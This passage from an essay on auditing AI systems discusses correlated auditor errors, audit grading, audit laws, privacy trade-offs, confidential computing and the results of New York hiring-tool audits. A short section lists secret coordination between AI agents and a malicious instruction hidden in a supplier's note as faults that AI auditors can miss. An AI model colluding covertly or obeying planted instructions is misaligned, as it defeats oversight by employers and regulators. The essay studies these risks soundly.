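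Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair of auditors has the same correlation, *n* of them are worth this many independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Ten AI auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent auditors (10 / 5.5). They would never count as more than two, however many the employer added.

This number describes how much information the auditors' average opinion contains. It does not give the probability that all ten miss the same fault, which depends on why their misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with reviewers who each miss 10% of faults and have a correlation of about 0.44. If the misses are correlated because no reviewer can detect certain faults, about 4.6% of faults will go undetected however large the panel is. If faults only vary in difficulty, nine reviewers together would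 miss about 0.9%. Data on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers would have to test panels of three or more.

The correlation of 0.44 comes from a study in which nine AI judges, from seven model families, provided about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits, but it suggests that buying models from different vendors isn't enough to make their errors independent. People's errors are also correlated, though less strongly. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict.

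### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a fairly ordinary internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In their example, a company uses an AI agent to check invoices. Its internal audit team repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. This audit has grades of 1 for control, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence.

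The figure comes from a model whose parameters the researchers chose. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses come from causes the two agents share. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. Varying the shared proportion from 80% to 95%, and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

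The 5.9% applies to two kinds of fault, a duplicate invoice and a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note. The result is zero for two others, an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the agents, because in the model ordinary logs contain no usable trace of either. The model also excludes anything the human auditors might notice themselves, so a team that telephoned a few suppliers could do much better.

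In the same model, an external firm that uses the company's own model family and has well-protected logs finds and reports 8.9% of faults of the kind it handles worst. An internal team with a different vendor's models and the best evidence scores 51.6% on the same measure. On these assumptions, changing the auditor's model is better than hiring an outside auditor.

That conclusion depends on how honest the internal team is. With the other values unchanged, the external firm would do better only if the internal team reported less than about a tenth of what it found. Such extreme suppression seems unlikely for a routine invoice error, but it is easier to imagine for a finding that threatens the company's main product. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

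### The weakest link or the average?

Ghanem and Al-Bander take the lowest of their three grades as the overall grade. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the auditee's own model on the auditee's own account of events, the grades are 3, 0 and 0. The overall grade is therefore 0, whereas averaging would give 1.

They argue that a company seeking an undeserved clean report needs only one way to defeat the audit. If the employer can rewrite the review log, it doesn't need to corrupt the auditor as well. Averaging the scores would let a high score for the auditor's independence make up for evidence that nobody should trust.

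The rule was tested on all 64 combinations of grades by comparing each summary with the share of faults the model would detect in the worst case. On a common scale, the average overstated an audit's strength in 92.2% of combinations and the lowest grade in 26.6%. But the two were almost equally good at ranking audits from worst to best, with rank correlations of 0.68 for the average and 0.69 for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades ranked audits slightly better, at 0.71, and overstated their strength less often, but understated it more.

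The test is also partly circular, because the model is built so that one failure can cancel out everything else. It multiplies the chance that an auditor catches a fault by the chance of reporting it, and gives zero if the evidence is too weak to show the fault. The result is also sensitive to details. When the researchers assumed that an organisation reviewing itself reports 20% of the faults it catches, instead of none, the average became clearly better than the lowest grade at ranking audits.

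Scoring an audit by its lowest grade or by its average can miss some important differences. Suppose one audit has a regulator's auditor and unprotected logs, while another has an internal team and the best evidence. Each has grades of 3, 3 and 1 in some order, so both have a lowest grade of 1 and an average of 2.3. But the worst-case detection rate in the model is zero for the regulator's auditor and 51.6% for the internal team. An audit with 2 for everything has a higher lowest grade than either, but its worst-case rate is 45.8%, below the internal team's.

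The lowest grade is therefore a useful warning, and a better one than the average, when the auditee has a motive to cheat. It is a poor basis for choosing between audits or setting a legal minimum, because a 2 for control is not equivalent to a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades and describe their proposed minimums as placeholders.

### What laws and standards require of auditors

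ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations' AI management systems. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it regulates these bodies' impartiality but does not address shared components or whether the auditee could have altered the evidence. It is also of limited use for the CV tool, because a certificate for how an employer manages AI does not establish that a recruiter reviewed a particular rejection.

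Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The corresponding laws in California and New York do not require such audits, and the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

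Because the developer retains the auditor, the arrangement would normally score 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The auditor also checks compliance with the Act, a narrower task than checking whether a model is safe. The Act is largely about catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with making a chemical or biological weapon. A tool that unfairly rejects women is outside that definition, however many it rejects.

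Other states have started with the auditors' qualifications. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for such laws, describes measures that Virginia and California enacted in 2026. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors. One California law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors. Another, AB 1405, creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

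A register could keep out incompetent firms. But if California's definition of an audit included journalists submitting matched pairs of CVs to a hiring tool, the law would restrict some of the auditors who are most independent of the companies. Raji and colleagues instead recommend using accreditation to give access to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

At the federal level, the main commitment is an accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their safeguards work, but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited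 AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may conduct them, but the criticism is sound if the accord does leave these terms undefined. A discussion draft in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification but is not law.

None of these measures for frontier developers would help someone rejected by the CV tool. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of hiring tools, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that its definition of an independent auditor concerns only the auditor's relationship with the auditee. An auditor with no ties to the employer could therefore meet that definition and correctly calculate the impact ratio from a spreadsheet the employer had edited beforehand.

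## Conflicts between audit access, privacy and security

An auditor who rejects the employer's edited spreadsheet and asks for the original records will see applicants' CVs and recruiters' working habits. If the auditor also asks for the model, they will see the provider's trade secrets. Verma and colleagues list conflicting principles among the obstacles to auditing AI. Better design can remove some of these conflicts, but others require choosing which principle takes priority.

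### Detailed logs and data minimisation

To show that the reviews were careful, the employer might log how long each CV stayed open and why the recruiter agreed with the tool, as well as the applicant, reviewer and time of each rejection. The log would then also be a minute-by-minute record of each recruiter's day and a file on everyone the employer turned down.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits such files. Organisations must use as little personal data as their purpose requires and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*).

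The best argument for detailed logs is that nobody can recreate a field that wasn't recorded, and an employer can't know in advance what a rejected applicant will later allege. The best argument against them is that the people recorded in them bear the risk. A rejected applicant may gain nothing from the employer keeping her CV, but a breach could expose it. The employer could also discipline slow recruiters using a log it created for auditors.

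Nian and colleagues hold that privacy constrains how an organisation collects, retains or redacts evidence, but is not part of auditability. A privacy violation can make a system less auditable, for example if a regulator orders the deletion of unlawfully collected records, but only because records are then missing, which their framework already counts. Assessing privacy separately also keeps the trade-off visible, since a combined score could hide a loss of privacy behind a gain in evidence. However, an employer judged on auditability alone would have an incentive to keep every record, so a framework needs a separate criterion for privacy.

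### Redaction and retention limits

The employer can reduce the conflict in three steps. First, it lists the claims that the log is needed to check and keeps only the fields needed to check them. Second, it replaces names with codes and has someone outside the recruitment team hold the list that matches codes to names. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of data protection checklists, recommends similar pseudo-identifiers for data that developers need to link to individuals. Finally, the employer sets a deletion date for each kind of record.

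With a coded log, an auditor can see that all 1,472 rejections have a reviewer and that reviewer R7 confirmed 200 of them in ten minutes. But the auditor needs the linking list to check that R7 is a trained recruiter. If the employer has destroyed the list, the auditor cannot determine whether a trained recruiter reviewed every rejection. The auditor also has to trust whoever redacted the log, who could have removed an embarrassing entry along with the private ones.

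While records exist, good system design can mostly resolve the conflict between audit access and privacy, but deletion is harder to solve this way. If the employer deletes CVs after six months, a woman who complains in the eighth month may still learn who reviewed her application, but no expert can judge whether the rejection was reasonable. Choosing when to delete the records therefore involves a trade-off between her interest in an investigation and other applicants' interest in being forgotten.

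### Sensitive data for bias tests

Removing ethnicity from the CV tool's inputs does not prevent ethnic discrimination, because a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity. In an example Van Bekkum invented, based on a real Dutch audit, an agency that pays student grants looks for fraud using each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. None of these directly reveals ethnicity. To find out whether they act as proxies, the agency has to know some students' ethnicity and test whether the three factors predict it.

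The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, which is one of its "special categories" of data. Explicit consent can lift the ban, but van Bekkum doubts that consent is valid in many cases, given the organisation's power over the person. A job applicant, for example, may well feel unable to refuse an employer.

EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds. Four of them (disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation) are also special categories of personal data under the GDPR, while sex and age are not. The employer can therefore calculate the women's impact ratio of 0.70 under the ordinary GDPR rules, but it needs an exception to calculate impact ratios for ethnic groups.

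The AI Act provides one. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, on the grounds that these can also be sources of bias. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and must meet six conditions:

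| Condition | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The employer shows that anonymous statistics cannot reveal the bias |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Codes replace names, and the scoring model cannot read the ethnicity file |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | Two named analysts have access, and the system logs each visit |
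| (d) No transfer to, or access by, "other parties" | The file stays with the employer |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | The employer deletes the file after fixing the tool |
| (f) Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | The employer writes down its reasons |

Strict necessity also affects how much data the employer may use. Van Bekkum suggests testing a subsample where possible, but a small subsample may miss bias. Suppose two ethnic groups had the same sizes and shortlisting rates as the men and women in the example. The gap in shortlisting rates would typically be about 3.2 standard errors in a random half of the month's applicants, which is hard to attribute to chance, but only about 1.4 in a random tenth, which chance could easily produce.

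Two of the conditions complicate independent audits. Condition (d) doesn't define "other parties", and an outside auditor appears to be one. The auditor might avoid this by acting as the employer's "processor", the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on another's instructions, if courts accept that a processor is not an "other party". But an auditor who follows the employer's instructions is hardly independent. It is safer for the employer to run the auditor's calculation while the auditor watches, and to hand over only the totals for each group. Even totals can identify people in small groups. For example, if all three applicants from one group were rejected, the totals reveal each applicant's outcome.

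After the employer deletes the data under condition (e), an auditor can read the result of the bias test but cannot recalculate it, so the auditor should check the result before the deletion. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether their audit records can verify deletions of such data. A deletion log can show that the employer deleted the main file, but it cannot rule out a surviving copy in a backup.

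Some auditors avoid sensitive data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used a tool that needs no data on ethnicity to look for groups the system treats differently. Van Bekkum considers such tests useful for a first impression. Such a test of the CV tool might show that applicants with foreign degrees do badly, but not which ethnic groups this affects.

Supporters of the exception can argue that without it, an employer could discriminate through postcodes and truthfully report that it does not know its applicants' ethnicity. Opponents can reply that a discriminating employer would want a file on applicants' religion and sexual orientation, and that the surest protection is not to create one. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on such data. According to Mondaq, European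 data protection authorities listed this use of data among their key concerns when the amendment was still a proposal. The final law applies the original six conditions to everyone it covers, so the added risk comes mainly from the number of organisations that may now hold these files.

Privacy law and bias testing directly conflict here, because the GDPR prohibits processing the data that the test requires. Legislators resolved the conflict by making an exception, and system design can only limit the harm to privacy. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes an audit system that keeps protected attributes strictly separate from the scoring process. The exception extends to deployers but does not require them to test for bias, so an employer that wants to avoid finding bias can still cite privacy as its reason for not testing.

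### Confidential models and supervised access

An auditor who can inspect the CV tool's model and code may be able to explain why it rejects more women. The provider has good reasons to limit this access. A competitor could copy the model, applicants who learned the scoring rules could tailor their CVs to them, and each additional person or computer with a copy could leak it. But a provider can also cite these risks to hide a defect, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal is meant to protect the system or conceal a problem.

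Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can have access that is both deep and secure. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. One of their suggestions is to show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For the CV tool, this could work as follows:

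1. The provider puts the model and code on a computer with no outside connection.
2. Two auditors sign the agreement and run tests of their own choosing, with the provider's staff present.
3. The provider checks the auditors' notes for trade secrets before the notes leave the room.
4. The public gets a redacted report, and the provider's board and the regulator get the full one.

The two auditors learn how that copy of the model behaves, but they still need evidence that the employer uses the same copy. Everyone else has to trust the auditors. The provider could also abuse the third step by calling an embarrassing result a trade secret, so someone outside the company should see the full report.

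Well-designed access arrangements can largely resolve the conflict between auditors' access and confidentiality. Public access still conflicts with confidentiality, because a model that anyone can inspect is no longer secret. Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can reduce this conflict by letting outsiders verify a result without seeing the model.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. The processor can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program it loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit system on this technology for cases where the provider and the auditor distrust each other. Applied to the CV tool, it would work like this:

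1. The protected environment starts a published program and attests to it.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the attestation. The provider then sends the model, and the auditor sends the test code and test applications, all encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
3. The environment runs the test and releases a single result, such as an impact ratio.
4. It signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes the statement in a public log.
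5. When the tool is in use, the environment checks that the model has the same hash before scoring anyone. Each score comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it.

This method hides the test applications from the provider and the model from the auditor. It might also satisfy condition (d) of the bias exception if the employer hosted the environment, because the auditor's program could then use the ethnicity file without any other party reading it.

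Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's cloud hardware, using three benchmarks and a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, while an unprotected graphics chip running the uncompressed model processed 202. They report that the prototype costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip. The second figure seems too low, because their own prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the protected system and $0.12 for the graphics chip give a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches the cost of an ordinary processor without protection relative to the graphics chip.

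If each application were 1,000 tokens long, retesting a month's 2,000 applications on the prototype would cost about $116 and take nearly 13 days. The same work would take under three hours on the graphics chip. The cost is trivial for an employer, which could shorten the wait by using several machines.

Newer hardware is much faster. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed well-configured language models by about 1% to 3%, although standard software set-ups lost 30% to 40% of their speed. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not measure attestation time. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, included attestation in their prototype, and it added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong objection to protected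 hardware.

The attestation is evidence that a particular program, model and dataset produced a particular result. It does not establish that the test was good or that the applications were genuine. Compression also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an audit of either the full or the compressed model is only approximate evidence about the other.

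Everyone must also trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date list of approved programs and the manufacturer's signing system. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security analysis, but an auditee that keeps the machine in its own building could attempt one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the model at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose it.

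### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince others that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a code that binds the provider to one model without disclosing that model. It then computes a proof that the committed model has the stated property, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment. The provider could later prove that the same model produced a given applicant's score.

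Proving a model's fairness by proving its output for every person in a test dataset is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best method for language models took 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the outputs for 2,000 people would take about three weeks.

FairZK calculates a limit on the gap between groups' selection rates without using individual outputs. It uses the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population, such as how far the groups' averages differ on each input. It then proves that the calculation was done correctly. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would need about four days for a network with 62,000. FairZK covers simpler networks than language models, so it would suit the CV tool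 only if the tool used such a network.

The proof's relevance depends on how well the statistics match the people the system assesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the statistics from a census, but the applicants for a particular job may differ greatly from the general population. Van Bekkum reports the same problem in the Dutch case, where public figures on ethnicity by postcode were probably unrepresentative of students with grants. Proofs based on a test dataset have a related weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass on data its provider knew in advance and fail on fresh data, so the auditor should supply new, independent data.

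Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can verify a model's computations, but not a recruiter's review of its results. If recruiters put rejected men back on the shortlist more often than they do equally qualified women, the employer's decisions will be biased even if every proof about the model is valid.

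## What audits of deployed systems have found

New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers have studied its results more closely than those of most audit laws. Employers must publish a summary of each audit on their websites and tell applicants that they use such a tool. In principle, this lets outsiders check both the tool and the employer's compliance.

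### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students to search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

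The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its own process fits this description.

Two employers could therefore use the same CV-screening tool and have different duties. An employer whose recruiters reject everyone with a low score needs an audit, but one that treats the score as one of five equally weighted factors doesn't. Applicants can't tell which kind of employer they are dealing with. The second employer might also be wrong about its process, since recruiters who confirm nearly every rejection may be giving the score more weight than they are supposed to.

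The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or in breach. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, which have different legal consequences:

| Explanation | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
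| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

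When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That employer had no audit because the law led it to avoid the tools there, which may not be what the drafters wanted.

The study tests independent auditability because outsiders tried to determine whether employers complied with the law without the employers' help. For most employers, they couldn't. A longer search of the public record would not change that, because there is no public list of employers that use covered tools. The exact rates are less certain than this conclusion. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that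 employers send only to applicants.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved copies.

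The two studies' figures for low impact ratios are not directly comparable, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. In *Null Compliance*, nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, the level set by the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The 13 distinct reports in *Null Compliance* had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one. This reconciliation is only rough, because low ratios probably cluster in certain tools and the samples differ, but it shows that the same audits can sound reassuring or alarming depending on whether ratios or audits are counted.

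All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The CV tool's ratio of 0.70 for women would have been the only low one from a comparison by sex alone.

Real tools may treat men and women more equally than the invented one, but employers may also withhold bad results. According to *Null Compliance*, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a clear incentive to do this, because the researchers put the maximum fine for a breach at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could help a claimant in a much larger discrimination case.

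Missing data makes the published ratios harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move a result. If *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies within these bounds:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

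Suppose 200 more people had applied through the CV tool without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 168 out of 1,000, or 16.8%. If it shortlisted them all, the rate would be 36.8%. Against the men's rate of 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23, so the published 0.70 would be compatible with either severe bias against women or an advantage for them.

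The researchers acknowledge that these extremes are unlikely. With bounds of this kind, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. Even 28% is a large share of results that a reader could wrongly take as evidence that a tool meets the four-fifths rule.

Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Even if the calculations in such an audit are correct, the result has no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

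Audits based on real applications have a different weakness, because employers that use the same tool may pool their data. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses. Those results may be accurate for the pool, but an employer that sets a higher cut-off score than the others could have a very different ratio.

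Pooling results across different jobs can also hide bias. For example, a tool might shortlist 40% of men and 20% of women for engineering posts, and the reverse for office posts. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each type of post, the pooled rate is 30% for both sexes and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

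These findings concern auditability. Readers can often use the published records to check that an employer produced the required ratios, but can rarely use them to judge whether the employer's use of the tool is fair.

### What the auditors could see

Auditors had trouble getting better evidence. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The law places duties on employers, but the vendors that built the tools often hold the data. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and non-disclosure agreements also hindered access. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for a proper audit.

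The city's guidance gave little detail about which records to include. The same interviewee pointed out that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors reported that people were guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is roughly half male and half female. An employer that assumed an even split among both its applicants and its shortlist would get an impact ratio of 1 no matter whom its tool selected.

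Interviewees disagreed on what made an auditor independent. Some companies had another department do the audit and called that independent. Several interviewees wanted to work closely with their clients, because help with data management made a better audit possible. Others thought an auditor should give no advice, and two who did advise clients refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Lam and colleagues' criterion audit, in which an external auditor checks whether the auditee's evidence is true, requires more than many of these arrangements provided.

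The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problem that arose, but not of how often. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits did not take part. The interviewees also had an interest in a larger market for their services. They reported that, for some clients, preparing for the audit produced a single document describing the system, which staff outside the technical team could use to question it. This benefit doesn't appear in the published ratios, and it means that even a weak bias audit can make a company easier to audit next time.

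None of this evidence tests overseeability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law does not specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it. Even an audit that counted the recruiters' corrections would not establish that they can recognise bad rejections. That would require a test like the experiments on overseers.

### One issue or seventeen

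DCWP, the agency that enforces the law, testified to the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would take an "education-first approach". The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants may not know when the law has been broken or have an easy way to report it.

New York's state comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their test calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

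The comptroller also repeated one of the agency's own checks. The agency had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one issue of non-compliance. The comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential issues, though these are unproven and one company could account for several of them. Because both reviewers had the same documents and published rules, the difference must come largely from how they did the review. The comptroller found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

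The agency agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Interviews could help with null compliance, since an investigator can ask recruiters how much weight they give the score. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to enforce the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The agency now has more money and staff and a division for data analysis.

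### Online platforms and public bodies

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the Union. The task is much broader than calculating an impact ratio. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or democratic processes. They must consider how their algorithms contribute to these risks, but the law does not prescribe a method for determining this.

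Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect traditional audit firms to fill that gap. They compared the Act with Britain's Online Safety Act and studied what companies had told regulators and how audit firms advertised their services. They warn that the firms' standardised ways of working could push out more ambitious research methods, or that those methods could be neglected amid subcontracting, other lines of business and tight deadlines. For example, a firm with a few months to audit a video platform might check that the platform has a procedure for assessing risks to teenagers. The firm would learn more by setting up test accounts to see what the platform recommends to them, but this would take longer and need different staff.

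This is a forecast about incentives, not a finding from completed audits. It is also in tension with the evidence from New York, where auditors' choices of data varied so much that readers could not compare the results, and some standardisation would have helped. Rules could address both concerns by fixing what auditors must disclose about their data and methods while leaving them free to use methods that go beyond the minimum.

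The Digital Services Act also lets "vetted researchers" from research organisations, whom the platforms don't hire, study systemic risks with data from the platforms. Once a regulator has approved a request, the platform must supply the data or an effective alternative. Terzis and colleagues say it is less clear whether this right extends to a platform's technical infrastructure. This access should improve independent auditability more directly than the yearly audit, because the researchers choose their own questions.

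The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. Problems among the other six included poor control over performance, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. Unauthorised access can also make a system's records less reliable as evidence.

In New York, the more basic problem was knowing which tools existed, since an auditor cannot examine a tool that nobody has listed. In August 2026, the state comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of how the city government uses AI. City & State (2026) reports criticism that the city relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list, published in March, documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but it does not show that the list is complete. In 2025, the comptroller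 had also found that the state had no effective framework for governing its own agencies' use of AI.

### Which audits lead to change

An audit can find a fault without leading to a fix. Birhane and colleagues looked for documented consequences of the audits in their survey, using a broad definition that included press coverage as well as fines and product changes.

The consequences of academic audits were often unclear. Academics rarely made demands alongside their findings. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts for audits of products, models or algorithms, compared with a third of those for "ecosystem" audits, which examine the people and institutions around a system, such as families and staff affected by a child welfare algorithm. The academic audits with the most visible effects tended to name a company publicly and attract attention from journalists, campaigners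 and regulators. *Gender Shades*, for example, examined commercial face analysis software and led to improvements in the products.

Outside universities, auditors who worked on behalf of the people affected had better results. After a Financial Times investigation, Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped get Ofqual's grading algorithm reversed and stopped the British Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications. Journalists' audits also led to regulatory action, and government audits led to fines. Among consulting agencies, which companies hire, Birhane and colleagues found one that had set a precedent for policy. The effects of the other agencies' work were unclear or unstated.

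The auditors with the least access had some of the most visible results, but access may still matter, and hired auditors may achieve changes that the public doesn't see. Consultancies often work under confidentiality agreements, so a company may repair a tool after a critical report without announcing it. Journalists and campaigners also choose systems that people already suspect, and the survey counted publicity as an effect. A fair comparison would need similar systems, some audited confidentially and others publicly.

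The cases suggest that an audit's result needs to reach someone who can force a change, or embarrass the organisation into making one, as happened in each of the successes. The quality of the evidence also matters, because, as Diakopoulos points out, an organisation has less room to dispute its responsibility when it cannot attack the auditor's method. For example, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 will find it easier to dismiss an audit with 200 unidentified applicants than one with complete data.

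### The charge of audit-washing

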